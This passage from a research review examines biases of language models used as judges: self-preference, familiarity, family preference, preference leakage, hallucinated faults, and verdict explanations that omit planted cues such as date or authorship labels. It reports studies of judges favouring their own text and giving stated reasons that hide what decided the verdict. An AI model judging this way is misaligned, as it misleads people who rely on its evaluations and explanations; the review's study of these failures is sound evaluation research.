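One control task, counting vowels, teaches a model nothing about authorship, but training on it lowered both recognition and preference scores on CNN/DailyMail to about 0.17. The model probably kept picking the summary with more vowels whatever the prompt asked, and its own summaries usually had fewer. Training on recognition may likewise have taught the model to pick its own summary whatever the question. Its recognition and preference scores would then match, but we could learn little from that about a judge without this training. The two scores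 are also less closely related for Llama 2. After training on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, its recognition score on that dataset rose from 0.505 to 0.592, while its preference score stayed at about 0.50.

Without fine-tuning, the causation could run the other way, because a model that cannot tell which summary it wrote may claim the better one. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested between 13 and 21 models and found that this habit is the main confound in tests of recognition. It also found that fine-tuning a model for recognition can make it favour its own answers when it later judges responses to everyday prompts from AlpacaEval. This supports the view that recognition causes self-preference, although a trained habit of picking its own text could also carry over to the judging task.

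It is also unclear how often an ordinary judge recognises its own text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models named the model that wrote a text with close to chance accuracy. When asked only whether they had written the text themselves, most scored below the 90% that a model could get by always answering "no". When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran the summary experiment with their baseline, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 no longer favoured their own losing summaries.

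### Familiarity

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, because the text is of a kind that it would be likely to write. Perplexity measures this. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens))

where the sum runs over all tokens. If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the average logarithm is −1.04 and the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, since it consists of tokens that the model considered likely.

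Wataoka and colleagues compared the verdicts of eight models with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with the voters on 94.5% of the pairs in which the voters preferred GPT-4's answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs in which they preferred the other answer. This 52-percentage-point difference was the largest among the eight models.

To test whether judges favour familiar text, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer. Four of six open models favoured the more familiar, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For these four, the results were about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, so it made little difference whether the judge had written the familiar text.

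This is good evidence that familiarity matters more than authorship for those models, but the models date from 2023 and were weak judges. The test excluded GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI does not provide the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured familiar text more than people did, but the dataset had no human votes on the models' own answers. The grouping also does not show cause and effect, since familiar answers may differ from unfamiliar ones in length, subject or quality.

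Later results suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the preferences of the open judge M-Prometheus-14B correlated at only −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variance. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference in rubric-based judging follows recognition and length more closely than perplexity.

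### Changing the style or the training data

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the role of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of two competing models in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". The two models then judged the rewritten answers. The researchers again used the DBG score, but this time excluded DeepSeek-V3 from the uninvolved judges that supply the ground truth.

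| Judge | Style | DBG before (points) | DBG after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

The scores fell in every case but did not reach zero. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that style contributes to self-preference and that content may too. Familiarity could explain the drop, but so could self-recognition, because rewriting also removes clues to authorship.

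The drop may even have nothing to do with either. It was largest for the 8-billion-parameter base model, whose answers competed with those of a much stronger model. If rewriting made the answers more alike in quality, the uninvolved judges would have given the small model more wins, and its DBG score would have fallen even if it had been guessing. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked that the meaning stayed similar by plotting numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting, but such a plot would not reveal small changes in quality.

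In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Afterwards the two models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points against each other. The paper gives two sets of comparison scores under the same model names. One set, 10.5 and 2.1 points, is probably for the base models. The other, 6.1 and 7.6 points, is for the developers' own chat versions. Self-preference was lower after the shared training than in either set. Models that learn from the same data write more alike, so a judge's own answers no longer stand out as more familiar. The training may also have made the models better judges, which could explain part of the drop from the base models.

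### Labels that name the writer

The story selections of Chae and colleagues make it possible to change what the judge learns about authorship without changing the text. Using scores from the blind round, they formed 40 pairs for each of their ten judges. Each pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had scored the two within 0.25 points of each other. The judge then scored every selection again, alone, under each of two labels: "your own selection" and "another language model". Half of the labels were therefore false. The average scores on the seven-point scale were:

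| Who made the selection | Label: own | Label: another model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label effect averaged 0.43 points. It was largest in the ratings for how closely the story elements depend on one another (0.57 points) and for originality (0.53), and smaller for coherence (0.29).

Compared with the blind round, the ten judges scored selections an average of 0.15 points higher under the "own" label and 0.28 points lower under the "another model" label. About two thirds of the effect was a penalty for other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and five other judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "another model" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 points under the "own" label but did not reliably change them under the other. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "another model" label, by 0.34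 points. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals written by the ten models and rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Models' real names have less consistent effects. In an early test by Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the names on two XSUM summaries reduced GPT-4's preference for its own from 0.73 to 0.32. On CNN/DailyMail, the same swap reduced it only from 0.94 to 0.89. Ansari and colleagues repeated part of their medical test with the model's name shown on every answer, which slightly weakened self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15 (95% confidence interval for the change −0.15 to −0.04).

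Names and anonymous labels may affect judges differently because a name carries a reputation, which can influence every judge, not only the model named. A judge may also fail to recognise a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous.

Ansari and colleagues found self-preference when the names were hidden, so labels cannot explain that result. The effect of labels shows that information about authorship can change a score, but not that judges work out the authorship for themselves.

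### Preference for related models

If judges favour familiar text, they should also favour text from models that resemble them. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four open model families. One judge from each family compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. The answers included some from other models in the judge's family, but none from the judge itself.

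To adjust for quality, Awuni and colleagues compare how often a family's own judge chooses that family's answers with how often the other three judges choose them. The table also shows the uncorrected measure, a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other families. Contradictory verdicts count as half a win for each side, and the last column is calculated from the published win rates.

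| Family | Wins from its own judge | Wins from the other judges | Corrected preference (points) | Uncorrected preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The uncorrected measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral, although both judges favour their own model families by 7.6 points. Adjusting for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs hardly changed the estimate of this preference. The true effect may be larger than the table suggests, because 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order of the answers was swapped and therefore counted as ties.

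The same data link judges' preference for their own model family to how familiar they find the text. Judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers an average log probability of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families' answers (perplexities of about 2 and 4). An answer's odds of winning were 35% higher when the judge came from the same family, and 12% higher after adjusting for this difference, a 61% fall in the underlying coefficient. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share of the preference that familiarity causes. A shared idea of what makes a good answer, for example, could make text both more predictable to a judge and more appealing. They also computed the probabilities from only the first 400 characters of each answer.

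Other studies also find family preference, but not in every family. In *Play Favorites*, GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, most judges favoured their own model or a related one more than human annotators and six control judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studies judges that also process images, reports that Qwen-based models tended to favour one another.

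The medical results of Ansari and colleagues suggest that family preference can be almost as strong as self-preference. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer as well as its ranking of the related model's answer. Combined with the 1.22 places for self-preference alone, it implies that a model ranked its own answer about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and that the related model ranked that answer about 1.2 places higher. Ansari and colleagues do not separate the two effects, so this is a rough estimate, which assumes that both judges count equally in the average.

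### Preference leakage

Models can also become related through training data. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text from a larger one, then use the larger model as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gives the student an advantage. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each model's answers, then had the three larger models compare the students.

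Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, but 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, so the student's win rate with its own teacher is 10/50 = 20% above average. Gemini's student also wins 60% with its own teacher and 40% with the other, so it gains 20% as well. The preference leakage score is the average of the two gains, here 20%. The actual scores, averaged over two benchmarks, were:

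| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every high score involves Gemini. If there are no ties, both gains come from the same disagreement between the two judges, as in the example, so we cannot tell from the score which judge favours its student. Gemini may have been the only judge that favoured its student, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that Gemini does not share.

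Further tests with GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students showed that the score depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. It was 23.6% when the judge had written the data itself, 8.9% when a model from the same series had written it, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series of the same family. Students that learned from the teacher's choices between two answers, instead of from its text, had a score of 5.2%. This suggests that the bias comes more from copying the teacher's way of writing than from adopting its preferences.

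The judges did not appear to recognise their students. When asked to identify a student's answers, they were right on 41% to 53% of single answers and 30% to 52% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Yet the three students' answers did differ, because a small classifier trained to tell them apart was 82.4% accurate. Rewriting the answers to remove the students' style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, both changes had a smaller effect, lowering the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

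A test with newer judges found no such bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) examined two small models trained to give dental hygiene advice, partly on text from Claude. If this training made the judge Claude Sonnet 5.5 favour their answers, its scores should have become more generous relative to those of GPT-6.1 Sol as the share of Claude's text in the training data grew. No measure of quality showed this change for both models. The test is indirect, though, because it could detect only a bias that grows with that share.

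### Which explanations compete

A judge should favour text that it did not write but finds just as predictable as its own if familiarity is enough to cause self-preference, but not if the judge has to recognise its own text. The results of Wataoka and colleagues, the family preferences and the judges that failed to identify their students all support the familiarity explanation, so self-preference is unlikely to depend on a judge correctly identifying its own text.

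Chae and colleagues doubt that familiarity matters much. A simple classifier could tell which model had made a story selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, so a judge's own selections should have seemed familiar to it, yet the blind judges showed no overall preference for them. But the study did not measure perplexity, and a judge's own selection may have been no more predictable than any other, because all selections drew on the same ready-made sentences, which appeared in random order. The result fits equally well with the idea that judges respond to differences in wording and style, which this experiment removed.

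The two explanations can also work together. A model may use familiarity as a clue to authorship and then score the text higher because it appears to be its own. The label experiments show that the second step is possible, at least when the prompt states who wrote the text. A judge could also mistake a related model's text for its own because it is familiar, which would explain family preference without treating relatedness as a separate cause.

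The label effect is compatible with all of these explanations, since it can add to any preference the text itself produces. It is still unclear whether familiarity itself raises scores or only accompanies something else that does, such as a particular way of arguing. To help settle this, Awuni and colleagues suggest making the same answer more or less predictable to the judge while keeping its quality constant.

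## How judges hallucinate

Judge hallucination takes three forms. The judge may invent a fault or misstate the text's content. It may read the text correctly but get facts about the subject wrong. Or it may fabricate an explanation that does not describe what produced the verdict, even if the verdict is right.

### Invented faults

Suppose a news article reports that a fire injured two people and closed a school. A model summarises it as "Two people were hurt and a school closed." The judge receives this summary, the article and a reference summary that mentions only the injuries. Because the reference doesn't mention the school, the judge labels the closure as invented and marks a correct summary as unfaithful.

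*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that judges often wrongly flag sentences that the article supports. The judge had a false-positive rate of 70% when given both the article and a reference summary, compared with about 31% when given only the article. When it had both, it appears to have relied mainly on the reference.

Incomplete references cause similar errors when judges grade answers to questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge with reference answers was too lenient on 5 of 624 answers and too strict on 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence of an error.

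### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a judge finds faults:

precision = real faults reported / all faults reported

recall = real faults reported / all real faults

Suppose a set of answers contains ten errors. A cautious judge reports six errors, five of them real, so its precision is 5/6 (83%) and its recall is 5/10 (50%). When prompted to search more thoroughly, the same judge reports 16 errors, eight of them real. Its recall rises to 80%, but its precision falls to 50%, and it invents eight errors instead of one.

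Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a judge flags 90% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are faulty, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 90%. If only 50 are faulty, the same judge raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and its precision drops to 32%. Precision on a test set with many faulty answers is therefore a poor predictor of precision when most answers are sound.

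*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on answers to Korean legal questions with those of human evaluators. As shares of all answers, the results were:

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: acceptable** | 61.2% | 10.8% |
| **Humans: faulty** | 0.9% | 27.1% |

Of all the answers, 28.0% were faulty, and the judge caught nearly all of these (27.1% of all answers), a recall of 97%. But it called 37.9% of all answers faulty, so its precision was 27.1/37.9, or 72%. More than a quarter of the answers it rejected were acceptable, which the overall agreement of 88.3% does not show. Most false alarms occurred when the reference answer was short and the judge penalised a response for giving more specific details.

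*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) studies the trade-off between precision and recall in models that review code. OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to quote parts of a program and comment on what is wrong with them. To obtain programs with known errors, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Contractors then rated critiques without knowing who had written them, noting whether each one caught the known bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

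Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But the models also invented more problems than the reviewers did. Models that invented bugs more often also tended to catch more real ones, and longer critiques contained more of both kinds.

McAleese and colleagues found a way to adjust this balance without retraining the model. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and kept the one with the highest value of

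predicted human rating + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique's score is its predicted rating plus λ for each passage it quotes. A short critique has a rating of 1.0 and quotes two passages, while a long one has a rating of 0.4 and quotes five. At λ = 0.1, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. At λ = 0.3, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6. Raising λ therefore produces more complete critiques that also contain more spurious claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts achieved a better balance than the model did at any setting, catching about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but leaving fewer invented ones in the review.

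All the programs in these tests had known bugs, so the results do not show how often CriticGPT would criticise sound code. In an experiment that comes closer to measuring this, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person checked the answer again with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers, so the critiques were useful. Still, about three in four reports did not substantially lower the rating, because the problem was either minor or nonexistent.

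A judge can also reject a faulty text for a fault it does not have. Counting these rejections as correct would overstate how well the judge finds errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell if a document is up to date, therefore scores each finding by the reason the judge gives.

### False beliefs without a reference answer

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on what it learned in training. Suppose the question is which planet has the most known moons, and the answer under review is Jupiter. Jupiter briefly held the record in early 2023, before astronomers announced dozens of new moons of Saturn. A judge that learned the older fact interprets the answer correctly but accepts it because it matches that outdated fact.

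*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts, though that figure comes from the most extreme setting and does not describe a typical judge. On a subset that people had also graded, the changes generally brought the judges' verdicts closer to the human ones.

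Some judges instead accept too many wrong answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 model answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. Software computed the correct answers, and only 20.4% of the models' answers were right. Without a reference answer, the small open model Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and judged 48.4% of all answers to be correct. This implies that it accepted only about 59% of the right answers, so its verdicts were not much better than guesses.

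Claude Opus did far better than Qwen3-14B, with a kappa of 0.56 compared with 0.09, but it rejected 30.7% of the right answers. Its kappa implies that it accepted only about 11% of the wrong ones. The study attributes the mistaken rejections to the judge's inability to check statistics about the underlying body of research. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge may therefore be too generous or too strict, depending on how it treats claims it cannot verify.

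### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a model that answers a question wrongly also misjudges other answers to it. Six models answered 200 questions on business, finance, maths and reasoning, and experts marked the answers as right or wrong. Five of the models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, each judge saw one right and one wrong answer and had to pick the right one. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa and split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

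| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Human reference, judge had been right | Human reference, judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge graded worse on the questions it had answered wrongly itself. A human-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on these questions from 0.30 to 0.83, so it probably graded poorly mainly because it lacked the correct answer, though the questions may also have been harder to grade for other reasons, such as long calculations. When GPT-4o received its own wrong answer as the reference, its kappa fell to 0.16.

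A model may not notice its mistake when it reviews its own answer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studies how consistently models apply a concept when they write something and when they later evaluate it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then solves the new question. If it picks another option, it has contradicted itself, which the experimenter can see without an outside answer key.

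Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models on 491 concepts and corrected for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. Consistency averaged 0.89 when models wrote an example of a concept and then judged whether it was valid, but only 0.58 when they had to give the right answer for a wrong reason and then evaluate that reasoning. GPT-5 scored −0.05 on the second test, which is about chance.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjustment for benchmark scores. A model that approves its own answer may therefore only be applying the same misconception twice. But this is a correlation across ten models, and the models made the mistakes when answering questions, not when grading answers. Krumdick and colleagues' results are more direct evidence that a model's errors carry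 over to its judgments.

### When the reference contradicts the judge

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. In one of their examples, the answer to a question about a goalkeeper is Gianluigi Buffon, and the researchers replace this reference with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They also write one candidate answer that names Buffon and one that names Lehmann. The judge's task is to check whether the candidate matches the reference, so the correct verdicts are:

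| Reference | Candidate says Buffon | Candidate says Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon (original) | correct | incorrect |
| Lehmann (swapped) | incorrect | correct |

A judge that believes the answer is Buffon may reject the candidate that says Lehmann, although it matches the reference. Lee and colleagues measure the effect as the judge's accuracy with original references minus its accuracy with swapped ones. They used either a plausible replacement, such as Lehmann, or a random one of the same type, such as the name of a person who never played football. Thirteen judges graded answers from four datasets. The drop was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions:

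| Judge | Accuracy before random swap | Accuracy after | Accuracy before plausible swap | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

With a swapped reference, a judge that rejects every candidate scores 50%, so an accuracy near 50% does not mean that the judge guessed. A judge that ignores the reference and follows its own correct belief scores 0%. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell most for candidates that matched the swapped reference. GPT-4o therefore probably rejected most candidates that conflicted with either the reference or its own knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50%, so it must also have accepted some candidates that contradicted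 the reference.

To check that conflict with the judge's own answers caused the drop in accuracy, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the swapped reference. The drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a false reference when it matched their own answers. The drop was larger when the false reference named a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly. This suggests that judges are less likely to overrule a reference on recent events than on textbook science.

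Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable, which fits their results for different-sized models in the same series. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and Qwen3-30B lost much less accuracy with reasoning than without it. The large drops may therefore occur mostly in older judges and in judges that do not reason before answering.

A judge can also be right to overrule a reference, because real references contain mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 maths and reasoning references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They also gave judges deliberately false references on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The judges' agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. Sometimes a judge noticed that the reference was wrong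 and graded the answer correctly, but judges usually did worse with a false reference than with none.

Judges are more likely to follow a false reference when their training does not strongly favor a different answer. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studies judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a software tool. These values depend on the particular task, so a model cannot have learned them in training as it may have learned who a famous goalkeeper is. The experimenters replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one. On two of three benchmarks, all four judges followed the change, accepting correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

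### Fabricated reasons

Suppose a judge compares two explanations of why the sky is blue, the first dated 2025 in the prompt and the second dated 1950. The judge picks the first, giving the reason that it is "clearer and more complete". The experimenter then swaps only the dates, and the judge picks the second for the same stated reason. That reason cannot explain the change, because the texts are the same.

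*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran this experiment on 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The table shows how often each judge picked the first text.

| Judge and dataset | First text labelled new | First text labelled old | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ELI5 | 72% | 42% | 30 |
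| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| GPT-4o, LitBench | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench | 77% | 73% | 4 |

Labels describing the writer also affected the judges' verdicts. Both judges favoured texts labelled as human over texts labelled as written by a language model, by 4 to 22 points. Labelling the writer as an expert instead of an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on ELI5 by 18 points. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

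The smallest shifts could be chance, since 4 points correspond to a net change of four verdicts. The prompt also asked for the chosen answer first and a brief reason second, so the judge chose before it wrote its explanation. A judge that reasons before choosing might mention the labels more often. A judge can legitimately consider the age of a factual answer, because an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but it should then have mentioned the date in its reason.

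Judges do acknowledge some influences. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. Perhaps a citation seems like a respectable reason to prefer an answer, unlike a date or a label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a later study of planted cues, describes judges that often decide consistently but for reasons they do not acknowledge.

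Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to measure changes in the explanation as well as in the verdict. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither should have been clearly better. The researchers varied only the labels:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: one summary has the label of a language model and the other that of an older summarisation program.
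- Flip: the two labels trade places.
- Placebo: a label that sounds credible but carries no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge first sees the flipped labels, then the original ones, and may revise its verdict.

With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases after the reveal. Tapwal and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels caused the changes. But the judges were not asked to reconsider without new information in any of the five conditions, so some may have changed their verdicts simply because they were asked again.

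The study's main measure of label influence is hard to interpret because it divides the shift towards the favoured summary by the total shift in verdicts. It can therefore reach its maximum of 1 even if only one verdict in 100 changes. With an ordinary prompt, all five judges scored 1.00 for the original labels but about 0 for the flipped ones. A judge that trusted the labels should have followed them in both cases. Perhaps the presence of any label made the judges favour the same summary, whichever one the label supported.

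Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by a reported average of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. That seems too high for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The figure may instead be Tapwal and colleagues' second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. Their results therefore support the idea that labels affect explanations, but the size of the effect is unclear.

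### What planted cues can prove

If a judge gives repeatable verdicts and changes one when only the label changes, the label decided that verdict. An explanation that does not mention the label omits something the verdict depended on. GPT-4o picked the first text in 72 of 100 ELI5 pairs under one labelling and 42 under the other, so the date labels must have decided at least 30 pairs, and the explanations for all of these were incomplete.

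The test proves that the judge omitted a cause, but not that it invented the reason it gave. In up to 70 of the 100 pairs, the verdict may have been the same with either label, and the judge may have chosen the text because it was clearer, as it said. Clarity may also have played some part in the other pairs.

A judge that resists planted cues may still give fabricated reasons. Tapwal and colleagues call this resistance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. For example, a judge could ignore every date and label and still favour familiar wording without saying so. A judge may also mention a label that did not affect its choice, so mentioning a cue is weak evidence that the cue influenced the judge.

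Having a second model check the explanation may not help. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this on explanations of why a system had denied a request, in cases where a program could determine exactly which facts had led to the denial. Three judges, including GPT-6 Luna, rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. When a faithful explanation was paired at random with an unfaithful one, the faithful one had the higher rating only 54% to 56% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

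The judges did much better when asked to rate something more concrete, whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. By the same measure, GPT-6 Luna distinguished valid from invalid explanations 97% of the time, and the weakest judge did so 67% of the time. Strong judges can apparently check what an explanation implies, even though they are poor at rating whether it is correct in general.

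### False beliefs that look like self-preference

Some evidence of self-preference is ambiguous, because a false belief shared by judge and generator can look like self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, which they interpret as self-preference. But this comparison lacks the baseline that Roytburg and colleagues introduced. A judge's own wrong answers all come from questions it could not answer, whereas some of the other models' wrong answers come from questions it could. The judge's lack of knowledge would therefore produce the same pattern even without self-preference.

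Giving the judge a human-written reference reduced the difference, which fits this explanation. The reference supplies the missing knowledge but does not change the answer's wording, so it should not reduce a preference for the judge's own style. The difference that remained could be self-preference.

A judge that shares the misconception behind an error can mistake the error for correct code. In a coding experiment in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), the task was to merge number ranges that touch or overlap. The winning program also merged ranges with a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found the faulty line, described what the line did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. When Gozel asked the judge to write the program itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its programs contained versions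 of the same misconception.

The difference between the judges is more likely to come from what they understood about the task than from family preference. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the program that received the high score, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller judge from the same developer, rarely accepted faulty programs. Haiku also solved the task in all three attempts, although three attempts at one task are a small sample.

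Judges from different developers can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts that a typed decision model gave on HealthBench. Three LLM judges made the same errors in 55.8% of their verdicts on those cases, about twice the 27.5% expected if the judges erred independently. *JuryProbe* (2026) warns that agreement among judges is weak evidence when they tend to miss the same false claims. Using a judge from another developer avoids direct self-preference, but it does not remove misconceptions that both models have learned. Some of the shared errors on HealthBench may actually be correct verdicts that were counted as wrong because of mistakes in the ground-truth labels.

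## Reducing both biases through the prompt and the inputs

People who use an LLM judge through a commercial service usually cannot retrain it, but they can change its prompt and inputs. Disguising who wrote an answer, or splitting the comparison into several smaller ones, may reduce self-preference. Providing source material mainly targets hallucination, because it gives the judge facts it would otherwise have to guess. Asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict could in principle reduce both biases.

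### Disguising the author

The simplest change is to leave out of the prompt any names and labels that identify a text's author. In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, judges gave the same text a higher score when the prompt labelled it as their own. Judges can also favour their own text without such labels, so Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the text itself.

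Mahbub and Feng had five open models answer multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of around 4,200 words, giving a short justification for each choice. The same models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and dropped contradictory verdicts. They were most interested in pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, since choosing it would be harmful self-preference.

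Before the comparison, a model that was not among the judges replaced two words in the judge's own justification with synonyms. For example, "the captain swiftly abandoned the vessel" might become "the captain quickly abandoned the ship". All five judges then picked the other, correct answer more often. Four further judges gave similar results:

| Judge | Correct picks when its own answer was wrong | Same, after two synonyms | Self-recognition | Same, after two synonyms |
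|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

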